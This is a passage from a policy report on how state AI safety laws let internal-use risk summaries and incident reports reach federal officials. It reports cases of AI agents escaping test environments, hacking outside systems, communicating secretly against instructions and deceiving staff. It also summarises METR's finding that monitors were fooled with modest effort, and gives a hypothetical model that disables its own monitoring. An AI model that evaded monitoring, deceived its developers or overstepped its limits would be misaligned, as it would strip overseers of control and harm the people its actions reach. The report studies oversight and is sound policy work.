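But the two companies were reporting a weakness in other people's systems. A company will find it harder to admit that its own model has evaded its monitoring, especially when the admission could lead officials to restrict the model. Some companies have made uncomfortable disclosures anyway. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models escaped a test environment, reached the internet and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Meta and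 OpenAI have also disclosed incidents. Unless a model deceived its developer or someone was injured, these events probably fall outside the states' definition of a critical safety incident, so the incident rules would not have required a report.

A company can also promise in advance to tell the government. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised to notify officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. The value of such a promise depends on its wording, and companies tend to word their commitments loosely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria from established risk management. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development. The study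 graded risk management in general, not promises to notify governments, but a promise to inform officials "as appropriate" would have the same weakness.

State law could make a developer's firm promise to notify the federal government enforceable. Such notification is not among the ten subjects a framework must cover, but a large developer that commits to it in its framework has to keep that commitment. In California, breaking it could cost up to $1 million. The developer can still revise the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Enforceability gives companies some incentive not to promise much.

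### Federal power to demand information

President Biden's 2023 order required companies to share safety test results with the federal government, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, CGTN noted. The order applied at the same computing threshold that the state laws now use, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents seek information from industry for national defense. Revoking the order did not repeal the act, so a president could try to require such reports again as long as Congress keeps renewing those powers.

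Officials can still demand particular documents. A grand jury or a congressional committee can issue a subpoena, and the Commerce Department can ask for test results before it grants an export license. These powers are compulsory and can cover unreleased models. But somebody has to suspect a problem before using them, and outsiders have no reason to suspect one in a model that hasn't been released.

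### The 24-hour duty

Some reports required by state law can go to the federal government. Developers in all three states have 24 hours to warn an appropriate authority, which can be federal, of an incident that could soon kill or seriously injure someone. This applies to smaller frontier developers as well as large ones, and to models used only in-house. The FBI would be a natural choice if, for example, a model had stolen funds and was trying to shut down a hospital network.

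The word "incident" greatly narrows the duty, because the only kind of incident that can occur before anyone is hurt is a model deceiving its developer. The nerve-agent finding came from a test and has hurt nobody, so the 24-hour period never starts, even if the danger is serious.

The developer also chooses which authority to tell, and a call to the local police might be enough. None of the three laws specifies what the disclosure must contain or requires it to be in writing. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes the California duty as a faster report to Cal OES, but the statute allows the developer to tell a different authority. Cal OES might then hear nothing until the ordinary report arrives, up to 15 days after the discovery.

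A developer could even argue that the urgent disclosure replaces the ordinary report, because California's duty to report within 15 days is "subject to" the 24-hour rule. New York's law has nearly the same wording, but the state's guidance rejects that reading. California would be wise to do the same, because otherwise the most urgent incidents might never reach Cal OES.

### Employees who go to a federal authority

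An employee can report a risk much sooner than a quarterly filing would, and can describe exactly what the company would rather leave vague. SB 53 protects a "covered employee" who warns a federal authority of a catastrophic risk and has reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial. Illinois will have the same rule from January 1, 2027. The protection applies even if no incident has occurred and the company has never released the model.

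Covered employees are those whose jobs involve the risk of critical safety incidents. They could be a handful of people on a safety team. The Institute for Law & AI notes that they could also be a substantial share of the staff, since anyone working on information security helps prevent the theft of model weights. The person who ran the nerve-agent test would almost certainly qualify, but an engineer who overheard the result at lunch probably would not.

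California law protects any employee who tells a government agency about a violation of the law, including a violation of SB 53. The engineer could therefore report that the company had left the nerve-agent finding out of its summary. But if the company had sent the finding to Cal OES, there would be no violation to report, and the engineer would have no clear protection for telling federal chemists about the danger. When a company follows the filing rules, fewer of its employees are therefore clearly protected if they warn the federal government.

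SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover contractors, consultants or outside auditors, as Luskin (2025) points out in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. This is a serious gap because companies often hire contractors to test their models for dangerous abilities. It also affects the auditors that six companies are about to hire under the White House accord. SB 53 would not protect an auditor if the company retaliated against them for reporting an alarming finding to the government.

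Luskin also objects that the law doesn't specify which agencies count as a federal authority, or whether a member of Congress does. She adds that "the Attorney General" could mean California's or the federal one, but that matters less here because the U.S. Attorney General is plainly a federal authority. The uncertainty about Congress is more troubling for an employee who no longer trusts the executive branch. The Institute for Law & AI raises the related problem that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. An employee could therefore be fully protected and still find that no one in the federal government considers themselves responsible for handling the report.

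California can fine a company only $10,000 for each act of retaliation, which is trivial for a large frontier developer. An employee's lawsuit is a better deterrent. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. The court can also order the company to stop retaliating and to pay the employee's legal fees. Illinois copied the ban on retaliation but none of these provisions, so employees there must rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

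New York's RAISE Act has no employee protections, but the state's general whistleblower law covers contractors and protects reports of a danger to public health even when nobody has broken the law, according to the Institute for Law & AI. That law also has no threshold of 50 deaths or injuries. A contractor who tests models in New York may therefore be safer reporting the nerve-agent finding than one in California.

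### Following a federal standard instead

To spare developers from reporting twice, all three laws let the state accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting in place of its own rules, if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. A developer that chooses to follow the federal standard must tell the state agency, and failing to meet that standard then violates state law.

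A state can designate a guidance document, so it could make a voluntary federal standard binding on any developer that opts in, though the details vary by state.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agency have to designate a standard? | No | No | Yes, if one qualifies |
| Must the federal standard require independent audits? | No | No | Yes |
| What can the federal standard replace? | The incident-reporting section | Only the duty to report incidents | Duties under "this Act," to the extent that the developer meets the standard |
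| Must the developer send the state a copy of its federal reports? | No | Yes, at the same time | No |

As of early December 2026, there is no sign that any of the three states has designated a federal standard. New York's and Illinois's provisions are not yet in force, and Congress has not passed a frontier AI law that a state could designate. The White House accord would not qualify because it provides for reports to a company's board, not incident reports to the government. No one could tell whether the June framework qualifies without seeing its terms.

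If California designates a standard, this route could leave the state knowing less than the federal government. Suppose a model in internal use deceives its developer and disables the monitoring of its own activity. A developer following the federal standard would report this to a federal agency but not to Cal OES. California officials could not review the incident, warn anyone about it or include it in their annual report to the Legislature. If the developer's federal report was late or misleading, California's attorney general would have the power to sue but might never see the evidence.

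The developer would still have to send Cal OES its internal-use summaries, so the state might learn of the episode months later if the company had assessed the risk. Cal OES can avoid most of the problem by designating only a federal standard under which the states receive copies. Illinois has less discretion because its agency "shall" designate a qualifying standard. New York's solution is simpler and requires almost no extra work from the developer, which has already written the report.

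### What no route guarantees

| Route | What federal officials would get | When | Is the developer obliged? | Models used only in-house? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | The model, for testing | Before and after release | No | If the developer offers them |
| June framework | Access to the model | Up to 30 days before release | No | Apparently not |
| White House accord | Nothing directly | No date for audit findings | No | Yes, but the board gets the reports |
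| Voluntary disclosure | Whatever the developer chooses | Any time | No | Yes |
| Subpoena or license condition | Documents that officials know to request | Once they suspect something | Yes | Yes |
| 24-hour duty | A disclosure of unspecified form | Within 24 hours | Yes, but it may tell a state or local authority instead | Yes, after an incident |
| Employee report | What the employee knows | Any time | No, but it may not punish a covered employee | Yes |
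| Designated federal standard | An incident report | As the standard requires | Yes, once it opts in | Yes, after an incident |

None of these routes reliably gives a federal official a timely, written account of a danger in an unreleased model before it hurts anyone. A model that deceives its developer comes closest to an exception, because the deception is reportable before any harm occurs and all three states may forward the report. For the nerve-agent finding, the internal-use summary is the only document a developer must write without an incident or a request. That summary could be three months old when it reaches the state, and no one is required to forward it.

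## What the summaries would add in a national emergency

In an emergency, federal officials would want to know what a model can do and whether its developer can still control it. They could learn both from an internal-use summary before anything went wrong, but only if the developer had written it candidly and the state had already received it.

### What a summary has to contain

California, New York and Illinois require "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use and specify almost nothing else about it. A developer does not have to name the model, describe its tests or explain how it reached its conclusion. It could probably comply with two sentences saying that it had assessed its internal models and judged the risk to be low, provided they were not misleading. The rules for published documents are also loose. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 noted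 that the bill set no particular standards for them.

A developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarize. It must follow its own safety framework, but Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) points out that SB 53 does not stop a company from publishing a framework under which it does essentially nothing about these risks.

Two papers from the spring of 2026 propose what developers should write. Delaney and colleagues compared the rules in California, New York and the European Union and drafted a single standard to satisfy all three. They built it largely from evidence that leading developers, especially Anthropic, already publish. A report should make a "safety case," a structured argument that using the model in-house is acceptably safe. It should consider two dangers, an AI system that misbehaves on its own and an employee who misuses or steals a model. For each, the developer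 should present evidence on three points:

- means, or whether the model or employee could do serious damage without anyone noticing;
- motive, or whether they would try;
- opportunity, or whether access controls and monitoring would let them.

The guide puts the material on employees in a separate confidential annex because a description of a company's defenses would help a dishonest insider. The nerve-agent finding would also go there, because the guide treats weapons tests as evidence of what an employee could do with the model.

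Charnock and colleagues started from research on internal deployment and what companies already publish about released models. They sorted possible disclosures into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, then weighed what each would tell regulators against what it might give away to competitors or attackers. In the table, an asterisk marks the four items they would ask for first because these offer a lot of information with little downside.

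| Subject | Delaney and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Test scores and weapons studies, compared with public models | How its abilities differ from those of public models* |
| Whether it misbehaves | Any concerning episode, even a minor one | Scores on tests of misalignment and of how well people can monitor its reasoning |
| Whether safeguards work | Share of known bad behaviors that monitors catch, and results of attempts to defeat them | Which safeguards are in place*, and how the company tested them |
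| Human checking | How much AI-written code goes into use without human review | Share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews* |
| Who has access | Number of people at each level, including those with helpful-only versions | Approximate number of employees and their seniority |
| Response to trouble | Past security incidents and how the company handled them | Behaviors the company watches for and its planned response* |
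| When to update | Within 14 days if a change undermines the safety case, otherwise quarterly | After any significant change or every 90 days, whichever is sooner |

Both lists rest on expert judgment, and neither paper tests whether such a report would help officials make better decisions. Delaney and colleagues wrote mainly for companies' own safety teams. Emergency responders would also want to know where the model runs and who can shut it off.

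One of the guide's recommendations lets a developer argue that internal use adds little risk beyond that of AI systems already available to the public. This fits poorly with the state laws, which exclude a danger from their definition of catastrophic risk only if the same information is publicly available from a source other than an AI model of this kind. If a competitor's public model could already help someone make a nerve agent, a developer following the guide might report little added risk, even though the state laws would still count the danger in full.

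Even a detailed report may be wrong. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot easily check one, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because their written statements can later be held against them. That argument is reasonable for public documents but less convincing for a confidential summary, which very few people can compare with the facts.

### What an outside review found

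A review by METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, illustrates what a well-supported summary might contain. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used those models. METR published the results in May 2026 and described them in its *Progress Report* (2026).

The reviewers ran the models on six sets of benchmark tasks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. They collected cases of misbehavior from public documents, their own tests and private reports by the companies, and asked the companies how they monitored their agents. One METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for three weeks and played the part of a misbehaving model to see whether the monitoring would catch it.

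METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment," a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or make it look finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. The agents were also much weaker at stealth and strategy than at software engineering.

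Companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behavior, but the researcher at Anthropic disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also been reading his notes, much as they can read a model's written reasoning. METR therefore thought current models would find the monitors very hard to beat.

An official facing an emergency would probably care most about another of METR's conclusions, that a rogue deployment could not have survived a high-priority effort by the company to shut it down. If a summary contained a finding like that, officials would know to start by getting the company to look for the agents and stop them. But METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so officials could not safely rely on an old summary.

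METR's access depended on the companies' consent. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies to keep getting work, CalMatters reported. METR's findings may still be right, and some were unflattering, but a state cannot count on such a review when a company has something to hide.

### A worked example from spring 2027

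Suppose a large developer uses an unreleased model in its California and New York offices. It follows New York's current guidance and sends summaries to all three states within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter.

**A. The finding.** On April 12, 2027, the company's safety team finds in a test that the model could evade its monitoring and attack outside computer systems. Nothing has happened yet, so there is no incident to report. The summary for April to June is due on July 30, 109 days after the finding. Only New York then has express authority to forward it to the federal government.

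The length of this wait depends partly on luck. If the team had reached the same conclusion on March 31, the summary would have been due 30 days later, on April 30. If the team had reached it on April 1, the wait would have been 120 days.

In its findings for SB 53, the California Legislature described incident reporting as a way for government to respond to new advanced capabilities that may threaten the public. But the Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 does not require a company to tell Cal OES of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law protects a safety employee who thinks the April finding shows such a danger and reports it to a federal authority that afternoon, but the company can wait until July 30 to tell the state.

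**B. The deception.** On May 10, the company discovers that the model has disabled part of its monitoring during ordinary work and hidden this from staff. If this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, it is a critical safety incident even though nobody is hurt. The company must then report it to New York and Illinois by May 13 and to California by May 25. All three states may forward the report.

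The report only has to describe what happened in a "short and plain statement," so it may leave out the April test, which showed how the model evades monitoring and what it might do next.

**C. The emergency.** On June 7, the company discovers that the model has broken into a hospital network and could soon kill patients. It has until June 8 to tell an appropriate authority. If it tells the local police instead of the FBI, federal officials might have to wait to hear from one of the states, which would receive their own reports by June 10 or June 22.

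| Stage | Company learns of it | Who must hear, and by when | Days allowed | States that may expressly forward it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Finding | April 12 | All three states by July 30 | 109 | New York |
| B. Deception | May 10 | New York and Illinois by May 13 | 3 | Both |
| B. Deception | May 10 | California by May 25 | 15 | California |
| C. Emergency | June 7 | An appropriate authority by June 8 | 1 | Not needed if the authority is federal |

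When the emergency begins, the April finding is eight weeks old, and the company has not yet had to report it to any state. The summary is not due for another 53 days. The FBI would ask the company what it knew, and the company would probably answer, so the summary would add little at that point. It would have been most useful in the four weeks between April 12 and May 10, when federal specialists could have helped test the monitoring and warned other developers that relied on the same method.

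### The 2026 attacks by AI agents

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and some unreleased models broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source software, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. The summaries exist for situations much like this one, because much of the danger came from models that no customer had used.

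Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake. Under the law's definitions, an attack that injures nobody generally has to do more than $1 billion in damage to count as an incident.

The rule on deception might have covered some of what happened, since Tom's Hardware also reported that agents under test had used defunct websites to communicate in secret after OpenAI told them not to. But a developer must report a deception only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer makes that judgment first. If agents deceive people as often as METR found, a company could easily start to treat each case as routine.

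When California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, the state alleged that the company had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). That is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. The state also accused OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation. OpenAI replied that it had shared information constructively and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified.

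If those 80 episodes injured nobody, none of them had to be reported as a loss of control. A good internal-use summary would describe such episodes, or at least give their total number. NPR does not mention whether OpenAI's summaries did. If a summary had given the figure, Cal OES could have shown it to the Attorney General without either office having to investigate to get it.

Coverage by NPR, by Tom's Hardware and in CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* does not mention any state sending reports about the attacks to a federal agency. This is only weak evidence that none did, because a state could have shared something in confidence. But the sharing clauses had little to cover, since California's applies to incident reports, which OpenAI may not have had to file, and the New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force.

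Federal officials could learn about the problem in other ways. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. It told CBS News that it had notified affected organizations. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* cites news reports that the Federal Trade Commission was also investigating OpenAI and other developers. Also in September, California's attorney general joined a bipartisan group of attorneys general in writing to Congress to ask for regulation, but they did not pass on reports.

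The attacks created support for wider reporting. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53. In November, a panel appointed by Governor Newsom recommended that developers report more kinds of incident within 48 hours, CalMatters reported. In the 2027 example, the shorter deadline would move California's report on the deception from May 25 to May 12. It would not apply to the April finding unless the state also began to treat some findings as incidents.

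### Who would act on a summary

Cal OES has had an AI specialist only since June 2026, five months after the duty to send summaries began. The specialist, Michael Chen, reports to the commander of the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center, and his job includes the risks of internal use. He previously worked at METR, where he advised developers on their safety frameworks and helped review one company's assessment of sabotage by AI agents, according to the California Council on Science and Technology (CCST 2026). With this background, he would be unusually well prepared to understand the April finding.

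Chen said he looked forward to reviewing developers' internal-use assessments with them, so Cal OES seems to intend to do more than the law requires. If six companies filed every quarter, the office would receive 24 summaries a year, which one expert should be able to read. Checking them would be harder, because METR needed access to the companies' models and private information to do that. Chen would also need help with the nerve-agent finding, because his background is in AI agents, not chemistry.

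Chen's employment bears on who may legally read a summary. CCST, an independent nonprofit, formally employs him and has placed him at Cal OES under a written agreement. If he reads the summaries, Cal OES already counts another organization's employee as "personnel" with a need to know. This slightly helps the argument that a federal specialist could qualify, though Chen works inside the agency and the specialist would not.

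New York's new office is less prepared. In the example, the person best qualified to read the summaries could be in Sacramento, while New York could have the clearest legal authority.

Outsiders know very little about what Cal OES has received. The web page where developers file, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, gives no count of incident reports or summaries. The office's first yearly incident report is due on January 1, 2027, and the State of California's tracking page for such reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, does not list one as filed. That report will cover incidents Cal OES has reviewed, so it may reveal nothing about the summaries. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Both may include any other information the issuing office considers relevant to model safety, so they could describe the summaries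 in general terms.

Even if a summary warned Cal OES of a danger, SB 53 would not let the office order a company to stop using a model or fix a safeguard. ARI accepts that the law is a good first step toward transparency but argues that it would be inadequate as a federal standard. It criticizes the law for having no emergency response mechanism and for not requiring companies to reduce the catastrophic risks they identify. The criticism is fair, although the Legislature set out to create transparency, not an emergency power. Newsom's panel has since proposed letting the state order shutdowns.

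The federal government can sometimes move very fast, as it did when it used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026. But export controls limit who may receive a model, and they would not stop one that was already evading its developer's monitoring.

In most emergencies, the developer would be the first to know and the best able to shut the model down. The government could still do things the developer could not, such as warning hospitals and power companies or telling other developers to check their own monitoring. It could also press a reluctant developer to act. For any of this, federal officials would need the technical substance of the finding, not just a statement that a risk exists.

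### Where the delay comes from

Suppose New York does not forward the April finding and Cal OES receives it on July 30. If the office takes 14 days to read the summary and its lawyers take another 30 to approve sharing it, federal specialists will see it on September 12, which is 153 days after the company made the finding.

| Cause | Days | Share of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly filing | 109 | 71% |
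| Reading the summary | 14 | 9% |
| Deciding whether California may share it | 30 | 20% |

The last two figures are guesses, but the sharing clause would cause as much delay as the filing schedule only if the lawyers took more than three and a half months. When New York holds the same summary, its office can avoid the legal delay if it notices the finding.

The sharing clause matters much more if California's lawyers decide that the answer is no. In that case, if New York has no copy of the summary because the company uses the model only in San Francisco, the summary might never reach the federal government. This is the strongest reason to care about the clause, but it applies to fewer cases than the delay from quarterly filing, which affects every summary.

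A lack of detail in the summaries could easily do the most damage, and measuring delays in days does not capture it. If the company wrote only that it had assessed its internal models and was managing the risks, the summary would be as useless on April 12 as on September 12. Clearer permission to share it would not help, and neither would a larger staff at Cal OES, unless someone there suspected a problem and asked for more.

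Delaney and colleagues' 14-day rule would save more time than any change to the sharing clauses. If the April finding undermined the company's safety case, the company would have to send Cal OES an updated one by April 26, which is 95 days sooner and two weeks before the model deceived anyone. If reading and legal review still took 44 days, federal specialists would receive it on June 9, two days after the hospital emergency began. To get it to them before the emergency, the state would also have to read it faster or settle the legal question in advance.

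## Ways to permit sharing without publication

A state legislature could decide in advance who may see an internal-use summary, so that an agency's lawyers do not have to work it out after an alarming one arrives. The quickest way to do this is to copy New York's clause. Legislators who find that clause too permissive could require the recipient to promise confidentiality, restrict sharing to emergencies, or have the developer send its summary to both the state and federal governments. Congress could go further and collect the assessments itself.

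### Adding the summaries to the sharing clause

The California Legislature could permit sharing by adding fewer than a dozen words, "summaries transmitted under subdivision (d) of Section 22757.12," to the sharing clause, which already lists incident and employee reports. It should also clarify that "personnel" in the need-to-know rule can include a recipient's staff, because a developer could otherwise argue that the rule bars Cal OES from sharing the summary outside the agency. Illinois could make the same changes and also add employee reports and unredacted audit reports.

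This would remove nearly all the legal doubt about future filings. In the 2027 example, a company finds on April 12 that its model could evade monitoring and attack outside systems. Without the 30 days assumed for legal review, federal specialists would see the California summary on August 13 instead of September 12.

The drawback is that the permission would be very broad. Cal OES could forward every summary each quarter to any federal agency, without asking for confidentiality or telling the developer. It would only have to "strongly consider" the risks first.

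The change has no obvious advocate. On November 18, 2026, Governor Newsom released recommendations for strengthening the state's AI safety laws, which a state agency had prepared with four outside experts and Cal OES. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes state safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. CalMatters' list of the recommendations includes wider incident reporting with a 48-hour deadline, but no change to who may receive the summaries.

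Wider incident reporting would still help, because California is already allowed to send incident reports to the federal government. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the September order behind the recommendations asked for rules covering "a range of loss-of-control incidents." If the Legislature adopted such rules, incidents like OpenAI's 80 losses of control during testing could become shareable without any change to the sharing clause. The finding that a model can guide someone through making a nerve agent would not become shareable, because it does not involve a loss of control.

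If the Legislature requires reports from the recommended independent testing but does not add them to the sharing clause, Cal OES will have better evidence than it has now but no clearer permission to share it. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority.

### Getting a written promise first

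Insurance regulators handle a very similar document. A large insurer must regularly assess the risks in its business and whether it has enough capital to survive them. The regulator receives a confidential, high-level summary of this Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA).

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate, wrote the *Risk Management and Own Risk and Solvency Assessment Model Act* (2012) as a template for state legislatures. Under the act, a state commissioner may share the summary of an insurer's risk and solvency assessment, including any trade secrets, with other state, federal and international financial regulators on request. The recipient must agree in writing to keep the summary confidential and privileged, and must verify in writing that it has the legal authority to do so.

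Verification would be especially useful for AI summaries, because a federal agency can keep a promise of confidentiality only as far as FOIA allows. The chemists' agency would have to identify the exemptions it could use before it received the nerve-agent passage, rather than after a journalist requested it. But the agency might not be certain that any exemption covered a passage about failed monitoring, and a strict verification rule would then block sharing even if the danger was urgent. A legislature could instead require the agency to name the exemptions it expects to use and to tell the developer about any FOIA request.

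The insurance template has much stricter terms for NAIC itself and for outside consultants:

- They may not keep the information in a permanent database once their analysis is finished.
- They must promptly notify the insurer if anyone requests or subpoenas it.
- They must let the insurer intervene in any case that could force disclosure.
- They may use the information only as the commissioner directs.

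A consultant also needs the insurer's written consent. None of these terms applies to a federal agency, which only has to protect confidentiality. That is a serious gap for AI, because a federal agency could keep a summary secret and still use it against the developer or the state.

An AI law should limit both how a federal agency uses a risk assessment summary and with whom the agency shares it. Federal agencies would probably refuse to let a state direct their work. They might more readily agree to use the summary only to assess and reduce the risk, and to ask the state before passing it to another department. A state would struggle to enforce even that agreement, except by refusing to share later summaries.

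The list of recipients would also need to change. The template covers "financial regulatory agencies," which excludes weapons chemists. The Washington State Legislature left out "financial," but its wording still excludes national laboratories because they are not regulators. An AI law would do better to name federal agencies with expertise in the particular risk.

*N.Y. Insurance Law Section 110* has a longer list of permitted recipients, which covers regulators of any kind and law enforcement, provided that the recipient agrees to confidentiality and verifies its authority in writing. The section exempts the documents from public-records requests only when NAIC or a consultant holds them, so it needs a separate exemption, as an AI sharing clause does.

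Section 110 covers the superintendent's insurance duties, so it does not govern AI summaries. But the superintendent heads the Department of Financial Services, which also houses DIGIT, the new AI office. The department already has a model for sharing confidential documents on written terms, and DIGIT could adopt a similar one by regulation or agreement, without new legislation.

Insurance regulators also limit what they share. NAIC's *ORSA Information Sharing Best Practices* encourages states to rely on a lead state's analysis instead of circulating the insurer's full summary. If a regulator doubts that another state can protect the document, it can offer a read-only copy, allow viewing only on site, or refuse to share it.

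On-site viewing would suit the nerve-agent summary well. A federal chemist could read the passage at Cal OES and advise its staff without taking a copy. The federal agency would have no copy to release under FOIA, although someone could still request the chemist's notes. Once New York and Illinois start receiving summaries, Cal OES, which has the AI specialist, could analyze a filing that all three states received and share its analysis with the other two. California would still need clear permission to share that analysis, since it would reveal much of the summary.

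According to NAIC's *Insurance Data Security Model Law (#668) FAQs*, more than a dozen of its model laws generally follow a 1999 confidentiality template that takes this approach. This is good evidence that governments can exchange sensitive company documents on written terms, but weaker evidence that the terms would hold between a state and a federal government that is trying to overturn the state's law.

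States should not copy the part of the template that keeps ORSA documents out of private lawsuits. That protection might make developers franker, but it would deprive people injured by a model of important evidence, and it isn't necessary for sharing a summary with federal chemists.

Under New York's ORSA rules (*N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 11 § 82.3*), a federal agency's request can be grounds for requiring a summary from an insurer that is normally exempt. An AI law could similarly let a federal request trigger an early summary. This would address the delay from quarterly filing, which accounts for most of the delay in the 2027 example, although a federal agency would first need some reason to ask.

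### Waiting for an emergency

A cautious legislature could allow sharing only after the governor declares an emergency, or when a summary describes a danger above a set level of severity. Few documents would leave the state, so this option has the lowest risk of leaks. It would also reassure developers that federal officials will not read their summaries out of curiosity.

Requiring an emergency declaration would block sharing when the summary is most useful. Nobody would declare an emergency over the April 12 finding, because nothing had happened yet. The June 7 attack on the hospital network might justify a declaration, but the summary is not due until July 30.

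A severity threshold is better, but one based on possible harm would exclude very little, because a risk counts as catastrophic only if the possible harm is enormous. A threshold based on likelihood would be circular, because Cal OES would need the chemists to tell it whether the nerve-agent instructions work before it could decide whether the threshold was met.

High thresholds make more sense for orders that stop a company from using its model. The FRONTIER Act, the main frontier AI bill in Congress, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless renewed. A mistaken order could do a developer great harm, while a chemist reading a harmless summary does it very little. Emergency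 powers are not much use if the government learns of a danger too late, and ARI, which argues that any federal law needs such powers, also recognizes that officials may first learn of a danger through transparency and verification.

A severity threshold could work well as a trigger for mandatory sharing. The law could let the agency share any summary on written terms, and require it to do so within, say, 72 hours if it had reason to think the danger was imminent. That would prevent an overcautious lawyer from delaying the most serious cases.

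### Agreeing on a channel in advance

A state agency could also sign a standing agreement with CAISI or another federal body. The agreement would specify who may read a summary, the secure system for sending it, the permitted uses, and an after-hours contact. Signing it in advance would spare the agencies from negotiating these terms during an emergency, such as an AI model's attack on a hospital.

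California already has some of what it needs to share information without publishing it. Its Cybersecurity Integration Center must coordinate information sharing with federal agencies, utilities, universities and others, according to the statute reproduced by Counsel Stack. California Legislature's *AB 979* (2025) also requires the center to develop a playbook on AI cybersecurity by January 1, 2027. The legislative analysis, California Legislature's *AB 979 (Irwin)* (2025), explains that the playbook is meant to let parties share information confidentially about threats to AI systems, and that the center must consider how the federal government is implementing its own playbook.

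The playbook could supply contacts and handling rules, but it mainly covers attacks on AI systems, which are a different kind of problem from a model that helps make a nerve agent. A playbook or an agreement also can't give Cal OES a power it lacks under its statute. If SB 53 bars sharing the summaries, the agreement would cover only incident and employee reports. New York's office already has the power and could sign an agreement as soon as its law takes effect.

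CAISI is an appealing partner because five developers have agreed to let it test their models. Its testers could use a summary of a risk assessment to decide what to examine, and they might be able to check the developer's finding themselves. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so developers might prefer to share the summary with an Energy Department laboratory, even though the laboratory might not have access to the model.

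Either government could also stop cooperating. In his November announcement, Newsom accused the federal government of a "reckless failure" to oversee AI, and the administration has directed its lawyers to challenge state AI laws. Technical staff may still work well together, and a written agreement would give them some protection, but this option depends more on goodwill than any other.

### Having the developer send it to both governments

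The developer could avoid the state's sharing clause by filing with a federal agency on the same day. Federal specialists would see the April 12 finding by July 30, without waiting for a state employee to notice it.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft that would have required the largest developers to report incidents to both federal and state regulators. Developers would have had 15 days to report, or 24 hours if an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Congress could apply the same rule to the summaries.

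A state would have more trouble, because it could require a developer to send a copy to a federal agency but could not make the agency accept, read or protect it. A developer might also argue that a state has no right to order companies to report to a different government. Filing every summary twice would create extra copies, including many that no federal specialist needs.

Getting the developer's consent avoids most of these difficulties. The state's filing form could ask whether the developer agrees to let the agency share the summary with named federal bodies. A developer that agreed could hardly claim later that the state had broken a promise or taken its trade secrets. Cal OES could add this question to California's form now, since nothing in SB 53 prevents it.

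If sharing requires consent, developers will agree to share a reassuring summary but may refuse when the contents are embarrassing or could lead to restrictions. A law could instead allow the state to share a summary unless the developer objects within a few days and identifies the passages that would cause harm. The agency should then make the final decision, so that the developer can point out a real trade secret but cannot veto a warning.

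### A federal law that collects the assessments

Unlike a state, Congress can exempt the documents from FOIA directly and control how federal agencies use them. It could also require developers to file directly with federal specialists, who would then receive any dangerous passage even if a state office failed to notice it.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, seven weeks after their discussion draft. Incident reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risk from their models, including risk from internal use. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and could sue developers that break the law.

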